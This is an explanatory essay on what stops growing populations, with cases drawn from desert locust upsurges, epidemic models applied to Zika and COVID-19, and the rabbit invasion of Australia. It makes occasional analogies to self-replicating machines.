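*Decoding 4-vinylanisole biosynthesis and pivotal enzymes in locusts* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows how the insects make the scent from an amino acid in their food. It also identifies chemicals that block the last step and make locusts gather less. Nobody has yet shown that this would prevent a swarm. Kang told Reuters, in *Locust swarming pheromone identified in step toward curbing plagues*, that researchers still had to find out whether desert locusts use the scent.

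### Why crowding feeds on itself

Gregarious locusts approach each other, which increases the local density and makes more of them gregarious. *Including population and environmental dynamic heterogeneities in continuum models of collective behaviour* represents this by assuming that a locust releases serotonin at a rate proportional to

x²/(1 + x²)

where x is the local density divided by the density at which release is half its maximum. When x is 0.1, serotonin release is 1 percent of the maximum. It is 50 percent when x is 1 and 90 percent when x is 3. Locusts that have gathered on a few green patches can therefore change quickly, while the same number spread over a whole plain would hardly change at all. The formula is an assumption rather than a measurement, but it fits the laboratory finding that the change reverses when the crowd breaks up. Locusts crowded for a single day return to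 solitary behaviour after four hours alone, although those with a long gregarious ancestry take days.

Locusts clearly move more as density increases, but the effect on population growth is less direct. A gregarious female usually lays fewer than 80 eggs per batch, compared with about 95 to 158 for a solitary one. Crowding helps the population mainly by making it mobile. A swarm that has stripped one area can fly with the wind to another where rain has fallen, so a local food shortage doesn't stop its growth the way it would for animals on an island. Gregarious locusts also eat some poisonous plants, which makes them distasteful to predators. A large swarm, like a cicada emergence, also contains far more insects than the local birds can eat.

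### Twenty times as many in three months

According to FAO's *Desert Locust*, locust numbers can increase 20-fold in three months, 400-fold in six and 8,000-fold in nine. Three months is about one generation. Eggs hatch after two weeks. The wingless young, called hoppers, become adults six weeks later, and the adults need at least another month before they can lay eggs.

A 20-fold increase is 4.3 doublings, so the doubling time is about three weeks and the per-capita growth rate is about 1.0 per month. At this rate, 10,000 locusts would become 80 million in three generations, enough for a square kilometre of dense swarm. Such growth depends on rain, because females lay their eggs in moist sand and hoppers need green plants.

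By the same rule, if each generation would otherwise be 20 times as large as the last, people have to kill 95 percent of the locusts just to keep the number constant. If they kill 90 percent, the population still doubles every three months.

### The upsurge of 2019–2021

Cyclone Mekunu struck southern Arabia in May 2018 and Cyclone Luban followed in October. Their rain fell on the Empty Quarter, a sand desert shared by Saudi Arabia, Oman, Yemen and the United Arab Emirates, and kept it suitable for breeding for at least nine months. Three generations of locusts bred there without anyone detecting or controlling them, according to FAO's *Desert Locust* (2021). By the rule of thumb, three generations can multiply a population 8,000-fold.

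The first swarms left the desert in January 2019 for Saudi Arabia, Yemen and southwestern Iran, where heavy rain had also fallen, and bred again that spring. Control was less successful in Iran and in Yemen, where civil war had severely damaged its ability to fight locusts (PreventionWeb, *Locust crisis poses a danger to millions, forecasters warn*). From there, new swarms spread east towards the border between India and Pakistan and southwest across the sea to Somalia and Ethiopia.

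In late 2019 the western Indian Ocean was unusually warm compared with the east, a pattern called a positive Indian Ocean Dipole. This brought exceptionally heavy rain to East Africa, and in December another cyclone hit Somalia. Swarms reached Kenya at the end of that month. Kenya's invasion was its worst in 70 years, and those in Ethiopia and Somalia were the worst in 25, according to *Insecticide Use against Desert Locust in the Horn of Africa 2019–2021* (2023). One swarm measured in Kenya in 2020 covered an area the size of Luxembourg, according to Interconnected Risks' *Desert locust outbreak*. At the highest density swarms reach, it would have contained about 200 billion insects.

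Governments and FAO had to build up most of their response after the swarms arrived, while COVID-19 disrupted the supply of pesticide and equipment. By the end of 2020, control teams had treated 1.3 million hectares, according to a report on ReliefWeb. The locusts had declined in India and Pakistan by then, but in November Cyclone Gati brought heavy rain to northern Somalia, and another generation bred there. Swarms from that generation flew south into Kenya in the following months.

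Locust numbers in East Africa fell in 2021. The spring rains were poor in much of Kenya and southern Ethiopia, and swarms there became fewer and smaller. Some locusts bred in northern Ethiopia and Somalia that summer, and conflict in Ethiopia hampered monitoring, according to Arizona State University's *Desert locust outbreak*. The rains at the end of the year then failed. FAO announced on 2 March 2022 that the upsurge in the Horn of Africa had ended.

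Swarms had spread across 23 countries. FAO had asked for $312 million, and FAO and its partners raised more than $243 million, according to FAO's evaluation of the response. Teams in Ethiopia and Kenya treated 1.6 million hectares, about half the size of Belgium, with broad-spectrum insecticides. Somalia used other products.

### Control or poor rains

Levant News' *FAO says desert locust upsurge in Horn of Africa ends* (2022) reports that FAO credited the end of the upsurge to "more than two years of intensive survey and control operations". Insecticides kill locusts on a large scale, and destroying swarms before they laid eggs reduced the next generation. The upsurge had also begun where nobody was controlling the locusts and grown where control was weak.

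However, the timing also fits the weather. Control teams were already treating large areas in 2020, and the rain from Gati still produced another generation of swarms. Numbers in the Horn fell for good only when the region entered its worst drought in about forty years. Locusts can also decline where there is little or no spraying. For example, the head of Mali's locust control unit said in *Fears of major locust swarms wane in the Sahel* (Mongabay, 2025) that long dry spells between torrential rains discouraged breeding there in the summer of 2025.

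A simple calculation shows why the question may have no single answer. The table gives each generation's size relative to the last under different breeding conditions and levels of control. The rate of 20 is FAO's, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Growth per generation without control | If control kills 50% | If control kills 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold (good rains) | 10 | 2 |
| 5-fold (poor rains) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
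| 2-fold (very poor rains) | 1 | 0.2 |

When rains are good, killing 90 percent of the locusts in each generation isn't enough to stop the population growing. Without that killing, the population still grows fivefold per generation when rains are poor. With both poor rains and a 90 percent kill, it halves each generation.

Dry weather also makes control easier, because it confines locusts to fewer green areas where teams can find them more easily, while continuing rain makes control harder. The area treated doesn't show how well control works, because teams spray more when there are more locusts. A good test would leave some infestations untreated for comparison, but few governments would allow this near farmland. Control probably saved many crops in 2020 and left fewer locusts to survive into the drought, but the evidence doesn't show that it could have ended the upsurge if good rains had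 continued.

Either way, the end came more than three years after Cyclone Mekunu and over two years after the swarms began to spread. Control would have been most valuable in the first nine months, when the locusts were in a single remote desert. A machine replicator could gain a similar head start in a war zone or any other place inspectors could not reach, and a drought would be much less likely to end its growth.

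### Earlier plagues and preventive control

New Vision's *Common questions about locusts* lists the plagues of the twentieth century as 1926–1934, 1940–1948, 1949–1963, 1967–1969 and 1986–1989. By this list, there was a plague in 33 of the 38 years from 1926 to 1963. From 1964 to 2026, there was one in only seven of 63 years. FAO classes the events of 2003–2005 and 2019–2021 as upsurges rather than plagues, and counting them would raise the later total from seven years to 13.

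Supporters of preventive control attribute most of this change to a strategy adopted from the 1960s, in which governments in the region worked with FAO to survey breeding areas after rain and spray locusts while they were still in small groups. Joyce Magor, Michel Lecoq and David Hunter argued in 2008 that this had made plagues rarer and shorter. The aim is to keep locusts from forming swarms rather than to eradicate them, because solitary locusts live scattered over too large an area.

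The timing supports this argument, but a long drought also began in the late 1960s in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and would have reduced breeding whatever governments did. The early plagues are better evidence that weather can end a plague without much help, because people had no effective way to kill flying swarms before modern insecticides and spray aircraft. But those plagues often lasted many years, so a population can do great damage before weather stops it.

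Wind helped to end the plague of 1986–1989. Locusts normally benefit from flying with the wind because it tends to carry them to where rain falls, but in October 1988 it blew swarms from West Africa out over the Atlantic. Some reached the Caribbean, about 5,000 kilometres away, and many others drowned. The plague was over within months. Control teams had also treated 25 million hectares in 23 countries, so again it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to their work. In the upsurge of 2003–2005, teams treated 12.9 million hectares, and a cold winter in northwestern Africa slowed breeding.

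The area treated has fallen from one major event to the next. This could be because control now starts earlier, because the later invasions were smaller, or because better surveys let teams spray less land. The strongest argument for prevention may be that large invasions have tended to start where surveys lapsed, as in Arabia in 2018. But exceptional rain preceded that invasion, so it doesn't show how much surveys alone would have achieved.

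### Insecticides and a fungus

The insecticides also harm other animals. In Kenya, teams applied too much fenitrothion, an insecticide, and killed birds and honeybees, according to *Insecticide Use against Desert Locust in the Horn of Africa 2019–2021*. In Ethiopia, honey production in 2020 was 78 percent below its level before the upsurge. Teams were spraying two insecticides at the time, at least one of them highly toxic to bees, but locusts also eat plants that bees depend on, and researchers did too little monitoring to separate the causes. ICPAC's *From Crisis to Innovation* adds that the campaign left stockpiles of outdated pesticide and many empty containers across the region.

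Killing birds also removes some of the locusts' natural enemies. Insecticides act quickly, but during the 2003–2005 upsurge, locusts could reinvade a treated area within weeks.

Somalia relied partly on *Metarhizium acridum*, a fungus that infects only locusts and grasshoppers. Its spores grow through the insect's outer skin and usually kill it in one to three weeks. Teams sprayed the fungus on nearly 253,000 hectares, and it worked well against hopper bands and swarms. They used an average of 39 grams per hectare, about twice the rate assumed when FAO bought the stock, so the stock covered less land than planned. The independent scientists who advise FAO on locust pesticides now rank the fungus as the first choice.

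The fungus can multiply inside locusts, as viruses do inside algae. But it needs humid conditions to produce new spores on dead locusts, so in dry country it spreads little by itself and people have to keep spraying it. It also kills too slowly to protect a field that a swarm has already reached. *Insecticide Use against Desert Locust in the Horn of Africa 2019–2021* recommends combining it with predation by birds, which the fungus does not harm.

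### The outbreak of 2025–2026

Northwestern Africa had another serious outbreak soon afterwards. In the spring of 2025, teams in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia controlled most of the locusts that had bred there. That summer, officials thought major swarms were unlikely. Cyril Piou, FAO's locust forecaster, warned in Mongabay that small swarms might still appear in the autumn, and that survey teams had not visited many possible breeding sites in the Sahara, partly because of insecurity.

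Some locusts had escaped the spring campaign, and the wind concentrated them in Mauritania. They produced one generation in August and a much larger one in October, and unusual rain in December favoured a third. The table tracks the outbreak with monthly figures from FAO's *A serious outbreak continues in the West* (2025), *Low temperatures slowed the Western outbreak* (2026) and *Latest updates of the locust situation* (2026).

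| Period | Hectares treated | Main developments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 10,180 | Large second generation in Mauritania |
| November 2025 | 33,273 | Many hopper bands and the first small swarms |
| December 2025 | 81,654 | Adult groups from Senegal to southern Morocco |
| January–March 2026 | 107,059 | Adults move north and breed in Morocco |
| April–June 2026 | 169,472 | Hoppers and new adults across much of Morocco |
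| July–September 2026 | 2,665 | Few groups left, mainly in Algeria and Libya |
| October 2026 | 80 | New groups in Mauritania |

Teams treated about 404,000 hectares in all, more than a fifth of them in June 2026. The outbreak then faded within weeks and did not become a regional upsurge. Control may explain much of this, since it started far earlier than in 2018. But cold weather had slowed the locusts in the winter, and FAO had expected most of the remaining groups to leave Morocco for the Sahel in July. Solitary adults were increasing in Mauritania by early September, so some of the locusts may have scattered in the Sahel and become solitary again.

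By November 2026, groups of hoppers and adults had formed in Mauritania again. FAO expects more breeding there, and possibly outbreaks in Mali, Niger, Western Sahara and southern Algeria. It also forecasts above-normal rain from mid-November in the Horn of Africa and along parts of the Red Sea, with a very strong El Niño and a positive Indian Ocean Dipole, the pattern that preceded the invasion of Kenya in 2019. But this time there are very few locusts in that region, and FAO expects only small-scale breeding there over the winter.

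## Epidemics that run out of people to infect

A virus can run out of people to infect because those it has already infected become immune, and it can no longer multiply in them. Epidemiologists have studied this limit mathematically since 1927, when William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the theory behind today's standard model.

### The SIR model

The SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Let S, I and Z be their shares of the population (most textbooks write the recovered share as R, the letter that also stands for the reproduction number). The shares change at the rates

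dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dZ/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the fraction of infected people who recover per day. An infection lasts 1/γ days on average, so R0, the reproduction number when everyone is susceptible, is β/γ. As people become immune, the susceptible fraction S shrinks and the reproduction number R falls to R0 × S. If each infected person at first infects 0.6 people a day for an average of five days, R0 is 3 and infections initially double every 1.7 days. When only half the population is still susceptible, R is 1.5.

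The number of infected people stops growing when R reaches 1, which happens when S equals 1/R0. The herd immunity threshold is therefore

1 − 1/R0

For an R0 of 3 it is 67 percent. If vaccination makes that many people immune beforehand, an epidemic can't start.

An unchecked epidemic infects more people than that. Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dZ = −R0 S, so S = e^(−R0 Z). When the epidemic is over, nobody is infected and S is 1 − Z. This gives the final-size equation:

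1 − Z = e^(−R0 Z)

The solution is 94 percent for an R0 of 3. According to *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe*, the equation also holds for diseases in which people take time to become infectious.

Epidemiologists call the gap between 67 and 94 percent the overshoot. When the epidemic peaks, 37 percent of the population has recovered and 30 percent is still infected. In a city of a million, those 300,000 infected people each infect fewer than one other person on average, but they still start chains of infection that reach another 274,000 people.

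| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Infected at the same time at the peak | Infected by the end | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 58% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 94% | 27% |
| 5 | 80% | 48% | 99% | 19% |

*Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) proved that the overshoot can't exceed 29.8 percent of the population, a maximum it reaches at an R0 of 2.15. At a higher R0, the overshoot is smaller because the virus has already infected most people before the peak. Restrictions that reduce contacts around the peak can prevent much of the overshoot, because fewer people are infectious when the population reaches the herd immunity threshold.

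Immunity wouldn't limit a self-replicating machine that used only ore and sunlight, because neither can become immune. It can limit computer worms, because people can patch their computers.

### Zika in the Americas

Zika, a virus that mosquitoes carry, reached Brazil around 2013 and spread through the Americas from 2015 to 2017. Most infections are mild or cause no symptoms, but infection during pregnancy can severely damage the baby's brain. Cases fell sharply in 2017, although there was no vaccine.

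The best evidence that immunity ended an outbreak comes from the Zika epidemic in Salvador, a city of about 2.7 million in northeastern Brazil. Netto, Moreira-Soto and colleagues (2017), in *High Zika Virus Seroprevalence in Salvador, Northeastern Brazil Limits the Potential*, tested the blood of 633 people for Zika antibodies, which remain after infection, and found them in 63.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 59.4 to 66.8). They estimated R0 at 2.1, which gives a herd immunity threshold of 52 percent, so the share with antibodies was above the threshold. Reported cases in the city fell from 35,261 in 2015 to 928 in 2016, while in the rest of the state they rose from about 32,000 to 58,000. Bad weather for mosquitoes across the state is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in Salvador.

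The survey tested new mothers, university staff, and patients with HIV or tuberculosis rather than a random sample. Antibodies were much more common in the tuberculosis patients (85.5 percent), who were mostly poor, than in the university staff (48.7 percent). Netto and colleagues fitted their model to the same survey, so their R0 estimate isn't independent evidence. By the final-size equation, an epidemic with an R0 of 2.1 would infect 82 percent of the population. The figure in Salvador was lower, possibly because the mosquito season ended or because exposure differed between rich and poor.

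Antibody tests for Zika are also unreliable where dengue is common, because they can react to dengue antibodies. Braga, Martelli and colleagues (2023), in *Seroprevalence of Dengue, Chikungunya and Zika*, surveyed 2,070 people in households across Recife, another city in northeastern Brazil. Correcting for the test's errors lowered their estimate of the share with Zika antibodies from 50 to 35 percent, with a plausible range of 20 to 51 percent. In another survey in Salvador, a similar correction raised the estimate from 63 to 73 percent. In French Polynesia, which had a Zika outbreak in 2013–14, surveys of the general population found Zika antibodies in 49 percent of people in 2014 but only 22 percent in 2015, according to *Seroprevalence of Dengue and Chikungunya Virus Antibodies, French Polynesia, 2014–2015*. Too few people could have died or moved away in a year to explain the drop, so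 it must come mainly from the tests, the samples or fading antibodies.

It is less clear that immunity ended the epidemic across the whole region. *Leveraging multiple data types to estimate the size of the Zika epidemic* (Moore, Oidtman and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 132 million people in Latin America and the Caribbean caught Zika, about a fifth of the population. Its national estimates range from 8 percent in Peru to 36 percent in Ecuador. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of Zika virus epidemiology* (McCain, Vicco and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published estimates of R0 lie between 1.5 and 4. Those values imply herd immunity thresholds of 33 to 75 percent.

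Immunity can be high in some places even when the average is low. Within Brazil, Moore and colleagues' estimates range from 2 percent in the cool southern state of Paraná to 77 percent in Sergipe in the northeast. The virus may have run out of susceptible people where mosquitoes spread it well, and may never have spread far elsewhere. O'Reilly, Lowe and colleagues (2018), in *Projecting the end of the Zika virus epidemic in Latin America*, reached a similar conclusion from a model of 90 large cities and islands. But they noted that dengue and chikungunya, which the same mosquitoes carry, had also declined in Brazil, so weather, fewer mosquitoes or immunity to one virus that protects against another could have contributed to Zika's decline.

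Some places also seem to have escaped Zika despite suitable conditions. McCain and colleagues cite a 2018 survey that found antibodies in only 3 percent of people in Rio de Janeiro. Roell, Pezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing vulnerability for future Zika virus outbreaks using seroprevalence data*, compared antibody surveys from 119 places around the world with a map of where climate and habitat suit the virus. In 69 of them, conditions were suitable but fewer than half of the people had antibodies. The map only roughly predicts how far Zika would spread, but the result is hard to explain if immunity alone stopped the virus. Moore and colleagues suggest that some outbreaks began so late in the mosquito season that the season's end stopped them before immunity could. Those places could have another epidemic.

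### COVID-19 waves that turned early

The virus that causes COVID-19 had an R0 of roughly 2.5 to 3 in early 2020, which implies a herd immunity threshold of 60 to 67 percent. Europe's first waves peaked long before that many people were immune. Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated that only 3 to 4 percent of people in 11 European countries had caught the virus by 4 May 2020, and a large survey in Spain found antibodies in about 5 percent. Immunity in 5 percent of people lowers an R of 3 only to 2.85. To bring it down to 1, people had to cut their risky contacts by about 65 percent.

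Researchers disagree about how much of this change was due to government orders. Flaxman and colleagues attributed most of the fall in R to lockdowns. Critics said their model let R change mostly on the dates when governments acted, so it could hardly show the effect of people becoming cautious on their own. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare nearby American businesses under different local rules. Visits fell by about 60 percent, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. But their study measured visits rather than infections, and a lockdown in one place may also have made people elsewhere more cautious. Voluntary caution and government orders probably both contributed, but the data can't cleanly separate their effects.

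Waves that peak because people change their behaviour also decline differently. In the SIR model, infections fall quickly after the peak because so few susceptible people are left. In *Awareness-driven Behavior Changes Can Shift the Shape of Epidemics Away from Peaks*, Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) noted that in much of the United States cases and deaths instead fell slowly or stayed on a plateau. They modelled people who take more precautions when daily deaths rise and relax when deaths fall, which tends to hold R near 1. The model produces plateaus and repeated waves like those in the data. But people often began moving around more before deaths had peaked, so explaining the pattern required adding fatigue and lasting changes in habits to the model.

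This check is delayed, because deaths follow infections by about three weeks. If infections double every three days, they multiply 128-fold in that time. People who waited for visible damage before acting against a machine replicator would have the same problem.

Manaus, a city in the Brazilian Amazon, had few restrictions and came closer to an unchecked epidemic. From antibody data, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that about 36 percent of its people had caught the virus when the first wave peaked in late April 2020, and that another 30 percent caught it by mid-August. They point out that the SIR model, with the city's R0 of 2.3, predicts almost the same overshoot, with 29 percent infected after the peak. But the model also predicts that 57 percent would be infected by the peak and 86 percent by the end, compared with 36 and 66 percent in the data, so the match in overshoot is weak support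 for it.

Uneven mixing may partly explain the early downturn. People with many contacts tend to catch a virus first, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly among the rest. Tom Britton and colleagues calculated in 2020 that differences in age and social activity could lower the herd immunity threshold for an R0 of 2.5 from 60 to about 43 percent. Others argued that it could be below 20 percent, but later waves struck many places where more than 20 percent of people had already been infected.

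*The mathematics of multiple lockdowns* shows that the end of an epidemic is stable only if immunity exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, a few new cases are enough to restart growth when contacts return to normal, as happened across Europe in the autumn of 2020.

### Variants that reinfected the immune

Manaus had a second wave in January 2021, and its hospitals ran out of oxygen. A new variant, Gamma, had appeared there. Nuno Faria and colleagues estimated that it was 1.7 to 2.4 times as transmissible as earlier strains, and that past infection gave 54 to 79 percent as much protection against it as against those strains. Fading immunity may also have contributed. The antibody data came from blood donors, who may not have been typical of the city, so the first wave may have been smaller than the data suggested.

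The Omicron variant, which spread worldwide from late 2021, evaded immunity much more. In Qatar, Heba Altarawneh and colleagues found that an earlier infection was about 90 percent effective at preventing reinfection with the Alpha variant but only 56 percent effective against Omicron. Suppose R0 is 3 and nine tenths of people have had the virus. With 90 percent protection, R is about 0.6 and the virus declines, but with 56 percent, R is 1.5 and a new epidemic begins, even if the variant is no more contagious than the old one.

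A variant that evades immunity can infect hosts that older strains no longer can, much as resistant bacteria multiply on nutrients their rivals can't use. By the autumn of 2022, about 96 percent of American blood donors had antibodies to the COVID-19 virus from infection or vaccination, yet it kept circulating. Immunity still helped a great deal, because protection against severe disease lasted much better than protection against infection. But people had to keep renewing their immunity through vaccination or another infection.

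### How long the vaccine took

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. The first person to receive a fully tested vaccine outside a trial was vaccinated in Britain on 8 December, 333 days later. This was very fast for a vaccine but very slow compared with the spread of the virus. Early estimates of its doubling time in Wuhan ranged from 2.3 to 7.4 days, and in March 2020 cases in several Western countries doubled about every three days.

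Thirty-three doublings turn one infection into more than eight billion, about the number of people in the world. If infections doubled every three days, this would take 99 days, and if they doubled every 7.4 days, about eight months. Even at the slower rate, the virus would have run out of people to infect before the first vaccination if nobody had changed their behaviour. Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine within days of seeing the genome. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time, and only about half of the world's people had completed a first course by the end of 2021. The vaccines prevented millions of deaths largely because changes in behaviour had kept so many people uninfected until then.

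### Damage before the turning point

An epidemic has to end, because it can't infect more people than there are, but this says nothing about how many will die. In the SIR model, the "recovered" group includes everyone who can no longer catch or spread the virus, whether they are immune or dead. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* points out that the rates at which patients need hospital or intensive care don't appear in the final-size equation. With an R0 of 3, a disease that kills 1 percent of those infected would kill about 9,400 people in a city of a million. One that killed 50 percent, with the same R0, would kill about 470,000, and the epidemic would turn at the same point. (A virus that kills quickly may spread less, and virus and host can evolve together, as they did when myxomatosis infected rabbits.)

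A disease with an R0 of 3 must infect two thirds of the population before infections begin to fall, unless there is a vaccine or people change their behaviour. COVID-19 had killed more than a million people by October 2020, when most of the world was still susceptible. The World Health Organization estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than normal. Zika killed few people, but Brazil confirmed about 3,420 cases of birth defects from it between November 2015 and October 2018, according to *Ten Years of Congenital Zika Syndrome*.

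### Persistence and disappearance

After an epidemic, a virus may die out in a population or persist at a low level. If an epidemic with an R0 of 3 has left only 6 percent of people susceptible, R is about 0.2 and most remaining chains of infection soon end. Births then slowly add susceptible people. In a population of constant size with an average lifespan of 70 years, the susceptible share takes about 24 years to reach a third, the level at which the virus can spread again.

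To persist in the meantime, the virus must keep infecting new people, which is easier in a large population. Francis Black reported in 1966 that measles repeatedly died out on islands with fewer than about 500,000 people and returned when travellers brought it back. A disease that disappears locally can therefore return. Smallpox is the only human disease to have disappeared worldwide, and that took a deliberate campaign.

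Chikungunya could soon return to French Polynesia, where it caused a large outbreak in 2014–15. *Social Mixing Patterns and Chikungunya Reemergence Risk in French Polynesia* reports antibodies in 67.6 percent of adults, but estimates that R had reached 0.95 in 2025 and will pass 1 by 2028. If people mixed evenly, that much immunity would put R at about 0.6, given an R0 of 1.78. The higher estimate assumes that people mix mostly with their own age group, which would help the virus spread among children born since the outbreak.

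Zika has persisted in the Americas. *Zika virus and male reproductive health* gives roughly 30,000 to 55,000 reported cases a year there between 2019 and 2023, with almost all of the 2023 cases in Brazil. Laboratories confirmed only 11 percent of the 2023 cases, so some of the rest may have been dengue. But Braga and colleagues estimated that 1.5 percent of people in Recife had antibodies from a recent Zika infection two years after the epidemic there ended.

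## Rabbits in Australia

European rabbits spread across most of Australia in about fifty years. Nothing people tried reduced their numbers for long until 1950, when scientists released a virus from South America. At first it killed nearly every rabbit it infected. Over the following decades the virus became milder and the rabbits more resistant, and biologists measured both changes as they happened.

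### Ninety imports and one invasion

Five domestic rabbits arrived in Sydney in 1788 with the First Fleet, the ships that brought the first British convicts and settlers. Records show more than 90 imports of rabbits to the mainland before 1859, and at least 30 percent of these imports led to releases into the wild. Some of the released rabbits founded local populations, but none spread far.

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria who wanted rabbits to hunt, asked his family in Somerset, England, to send him some. A relative later recalled that the family could catch only six wild rabbits and added seven that villagers had kept in hutches. Twenty-four rabbits arrived on Christmas Day, so the original 13 had probably bred before or during the 80-day voyage. Within three years there were thousands. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, their number had doubled every five or six months.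 The rabbits then spread at about 100 km a year, faster than any other introduced mammal on record, and within about fifty years they occupied an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal.

Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, tested whether Austin's shipment caused the invasion. They compared the protein-coding DNA of 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia and 55 each from Britain and France. Of the 62 mainland rabbits, 57 belonged to a single genetic group that extended over thousands of kilometres. The exceptions were four from Sydney and one from Cattai, about 50 km away. The main group had both wild and domestic ancestry, and its closest British relatives lived in the southwest, where Austin's family had caught rabbits for the shipment. Using DNA inherited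 only from the mother, the researchers traced the mainland rabbits to about five females. Genetic diversity also fell with distance from Austin's estate, as expected if a few rabbits founded each new population.

Other geneticists earlier analysed 413 rabbits from 18 places and concluded that several separate introductions had contributed to the invasion. They found six genetic groups, and rabbits that lived farther apart were not consistently more different genetically. Alves and colleagues reply that the earlier work included no European rabbits for comparison, and that its Sydney rabbits, which do come from a separate introduction, may have hidden the effect of distance on genetic difference. Alves and colleagues have stronger evidence that most of the rabbits share a single origin, but it doesn't show how the rabbits travelled.

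They probably had a lot of human help. In the standard model of a spreading population, animals wander at random and the front advances at the speed

v = 2√(rD)

where r is the per-capita growth rate and D measures how widely the animals wander. The typical distance an animal moves in a year is then v/√r. With a speed of 100 km a year and an r of 1.5 per year, which matches the early growth on Austin's estate, that distance is about 80 km. Field studies indicate that young rabbits leaving home rarely go more than 500 metres. A few very long journeys can make a front advance faster than this model allows, but newspapers of the time also reported many deliberate releases. Settlers could have carried Austin's rabbits and their descendants across the country, which would fit both the single origin and the speed. People would probably also carry a self-copying machine around if they found it useful.

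### How often introductions fail

Most introduced species never become pests. According to the "tens rule", about one in ten imported species establishes a lasting population, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. The rule came from British data and has large exceptions. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* cites one that the rule's proposers recognised: 61 percent of the organisms released to control weeds became established, and 32 percent were successful. People usually choose such organisms for the task and release many individuals. The figures in *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* imply that 36 of 95 exotic bird species, or 38 percent, became established in Taiwan. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found in 2005 that about half of the vertebrates introduced between Europe and North America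 became established, and about half of those spread.

Success also depends on the species and on how many animals people release. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* finds that mammals that produce more young are more likely to establish and to spread. Rabbits breed very fast, so the long run of failures in Australia needs an explanation. Thirty percent of 90 imports is 27 releases. The chance that none of them started an invasion would be 76 percent if each had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, 6 percent if each had a 10 percent chance, and less than 0.1 percent if each had a 25 percent chance.

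However, the releases were not independent trials, because most of the early rabbits came from domestic stock. People described them as tame, with fancy colours and floppy ears. Seventy years of failure was therefore weak evidence of what wild rabbits would do. Repeated failures of one kind of self-copying machine would likewise be weak evidence about a different design.

### Enemy release, ancestry and farmland

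Enemy release is the advantage a species gains in a new place because its natural enemies are absent there. Introduced species tend to leave many of their parasites behind. Mark Torchin and colleagues reported in 2003 that 26 animal species had an average of 16 kinds of parasite in their native ranges and seven where people had introduced them. But this doesn't show that the lost parasites had been limiting the animals' numbers.

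Tests of the whole hypothesis are almost evenly divided. *Machine learning with the hierarchy‐of‐hypotheses (HoH) approach discovers novel pattern* counts 105 that support it, 101 that cast doubt on it and 42 with inconsistent results. Support came mainly from studies that compared the same species in its native and new ranges. Studies that compared invaders with native species living alongside them were more likely to cast doubt on the hypothesis, although this comparison matters more if the invader has to compete with those species. *When the novelty wears off* (2025) also reports little evidence that invaders suffer less damage than native species.

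The advantage may also be temporary. *When the novelty wears off* cites an analysis in which it lasted as little as 50 years for plants, because local enemies adapted to the introduced plants and enemies from their original range followed them. But Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues found in *The great escape* (2023) that time since introduction did not explain differences in enemy release between plants.

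Rabbits in Australia had escaped several enemies, including the European rabbit flea and predators such as the Iberian lynx. Settlers also killed native predators. *The Changing Legal Status of Cats in Australia* lists dingoes and quolls (small marsupial carnivores) among the animals they marked for destruction. When researchers in New South Wales removed foxes and cats from some areas in the 1980s, the rabbits there increased and stayed numerous after the predators returned. This fits the type III functional response, in which predators can control sparse prey but not abundant prey.

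Enemy release can't explain why only Austin's rabbits spread, because the earlier imports had left the same enemies behind. Farming is a better candidate because it changed over time. By 1859 sheep farmers had opened up large areas of pasture and killed many predators, so Austin may simply have released his rabbits at the right moment. Alves and colleagues object that in that case several local populations should have expanded, not just one. They also point out that rabbits lived in New Zealand and Tasmania for decades without becoming serious pests, then multiplied rapidly in the 1860s, around the time rabbits with wild ancestry arrived.

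This argument is good but not conclusive. Pasture was expanding in New Zealand and Tasmania too, and the first population to grow quickly could have overrun the others before they could spread. The Cattai rabbit had more wild British ancestry than the invaders, yet its relatives apparently never spread, perhaps because Austin's rabbits already occupied the land around them. With only one successful shipment, we can't fully separate the effect of ancestry from those of timing and luck. Wild ancestry seems the most likely reason these rabbits invaded and earlier ones did not, while pasture and the lack of enemies help explain how the continent came to support so many.

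### Fences and poison

Nobody knows how many rabbits Australia had at their peak. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) says there were probably hundreds of millions before 1950, and possibly ten times more. *The current status and future directions of myxoma virus* estimates three billion. By then food and drought were the main limits on their numbers, and some farmers had abandoned their land.

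Farmers shot, trapped and poisoned rabbits and destroyed their warrens. These methods can work well on a single property, and landholders still use them, but they could not control rabbits across the continent. At the early growth rate on Austin's estate, hunters would have had to kill more than three quarters of the rabbits every year to keep the population constant. Rabbits multiply more slowly when they are crowded, but killing some leaves more food for the rest, which then raise more young.

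Governments also built long fences, which failed to stop the spread, as *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* notes. Western Australia began a fence more than 1,800 km long in 1901, but rabbits had crossed its line before workers finished it in 1907.

### The release of myxoma virus

Myxoma virus comes from the tapeti, a South American forest rabbit, in which it causes little more than a lump in the skin. Mosquitoes and fleas carry it on their mouthparts. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, a disease that suppresses the immune system and makes the head and eyelids swell. The strain that Australian scientists released killed an estimated 99.8 percent of infected rabbits in tests.

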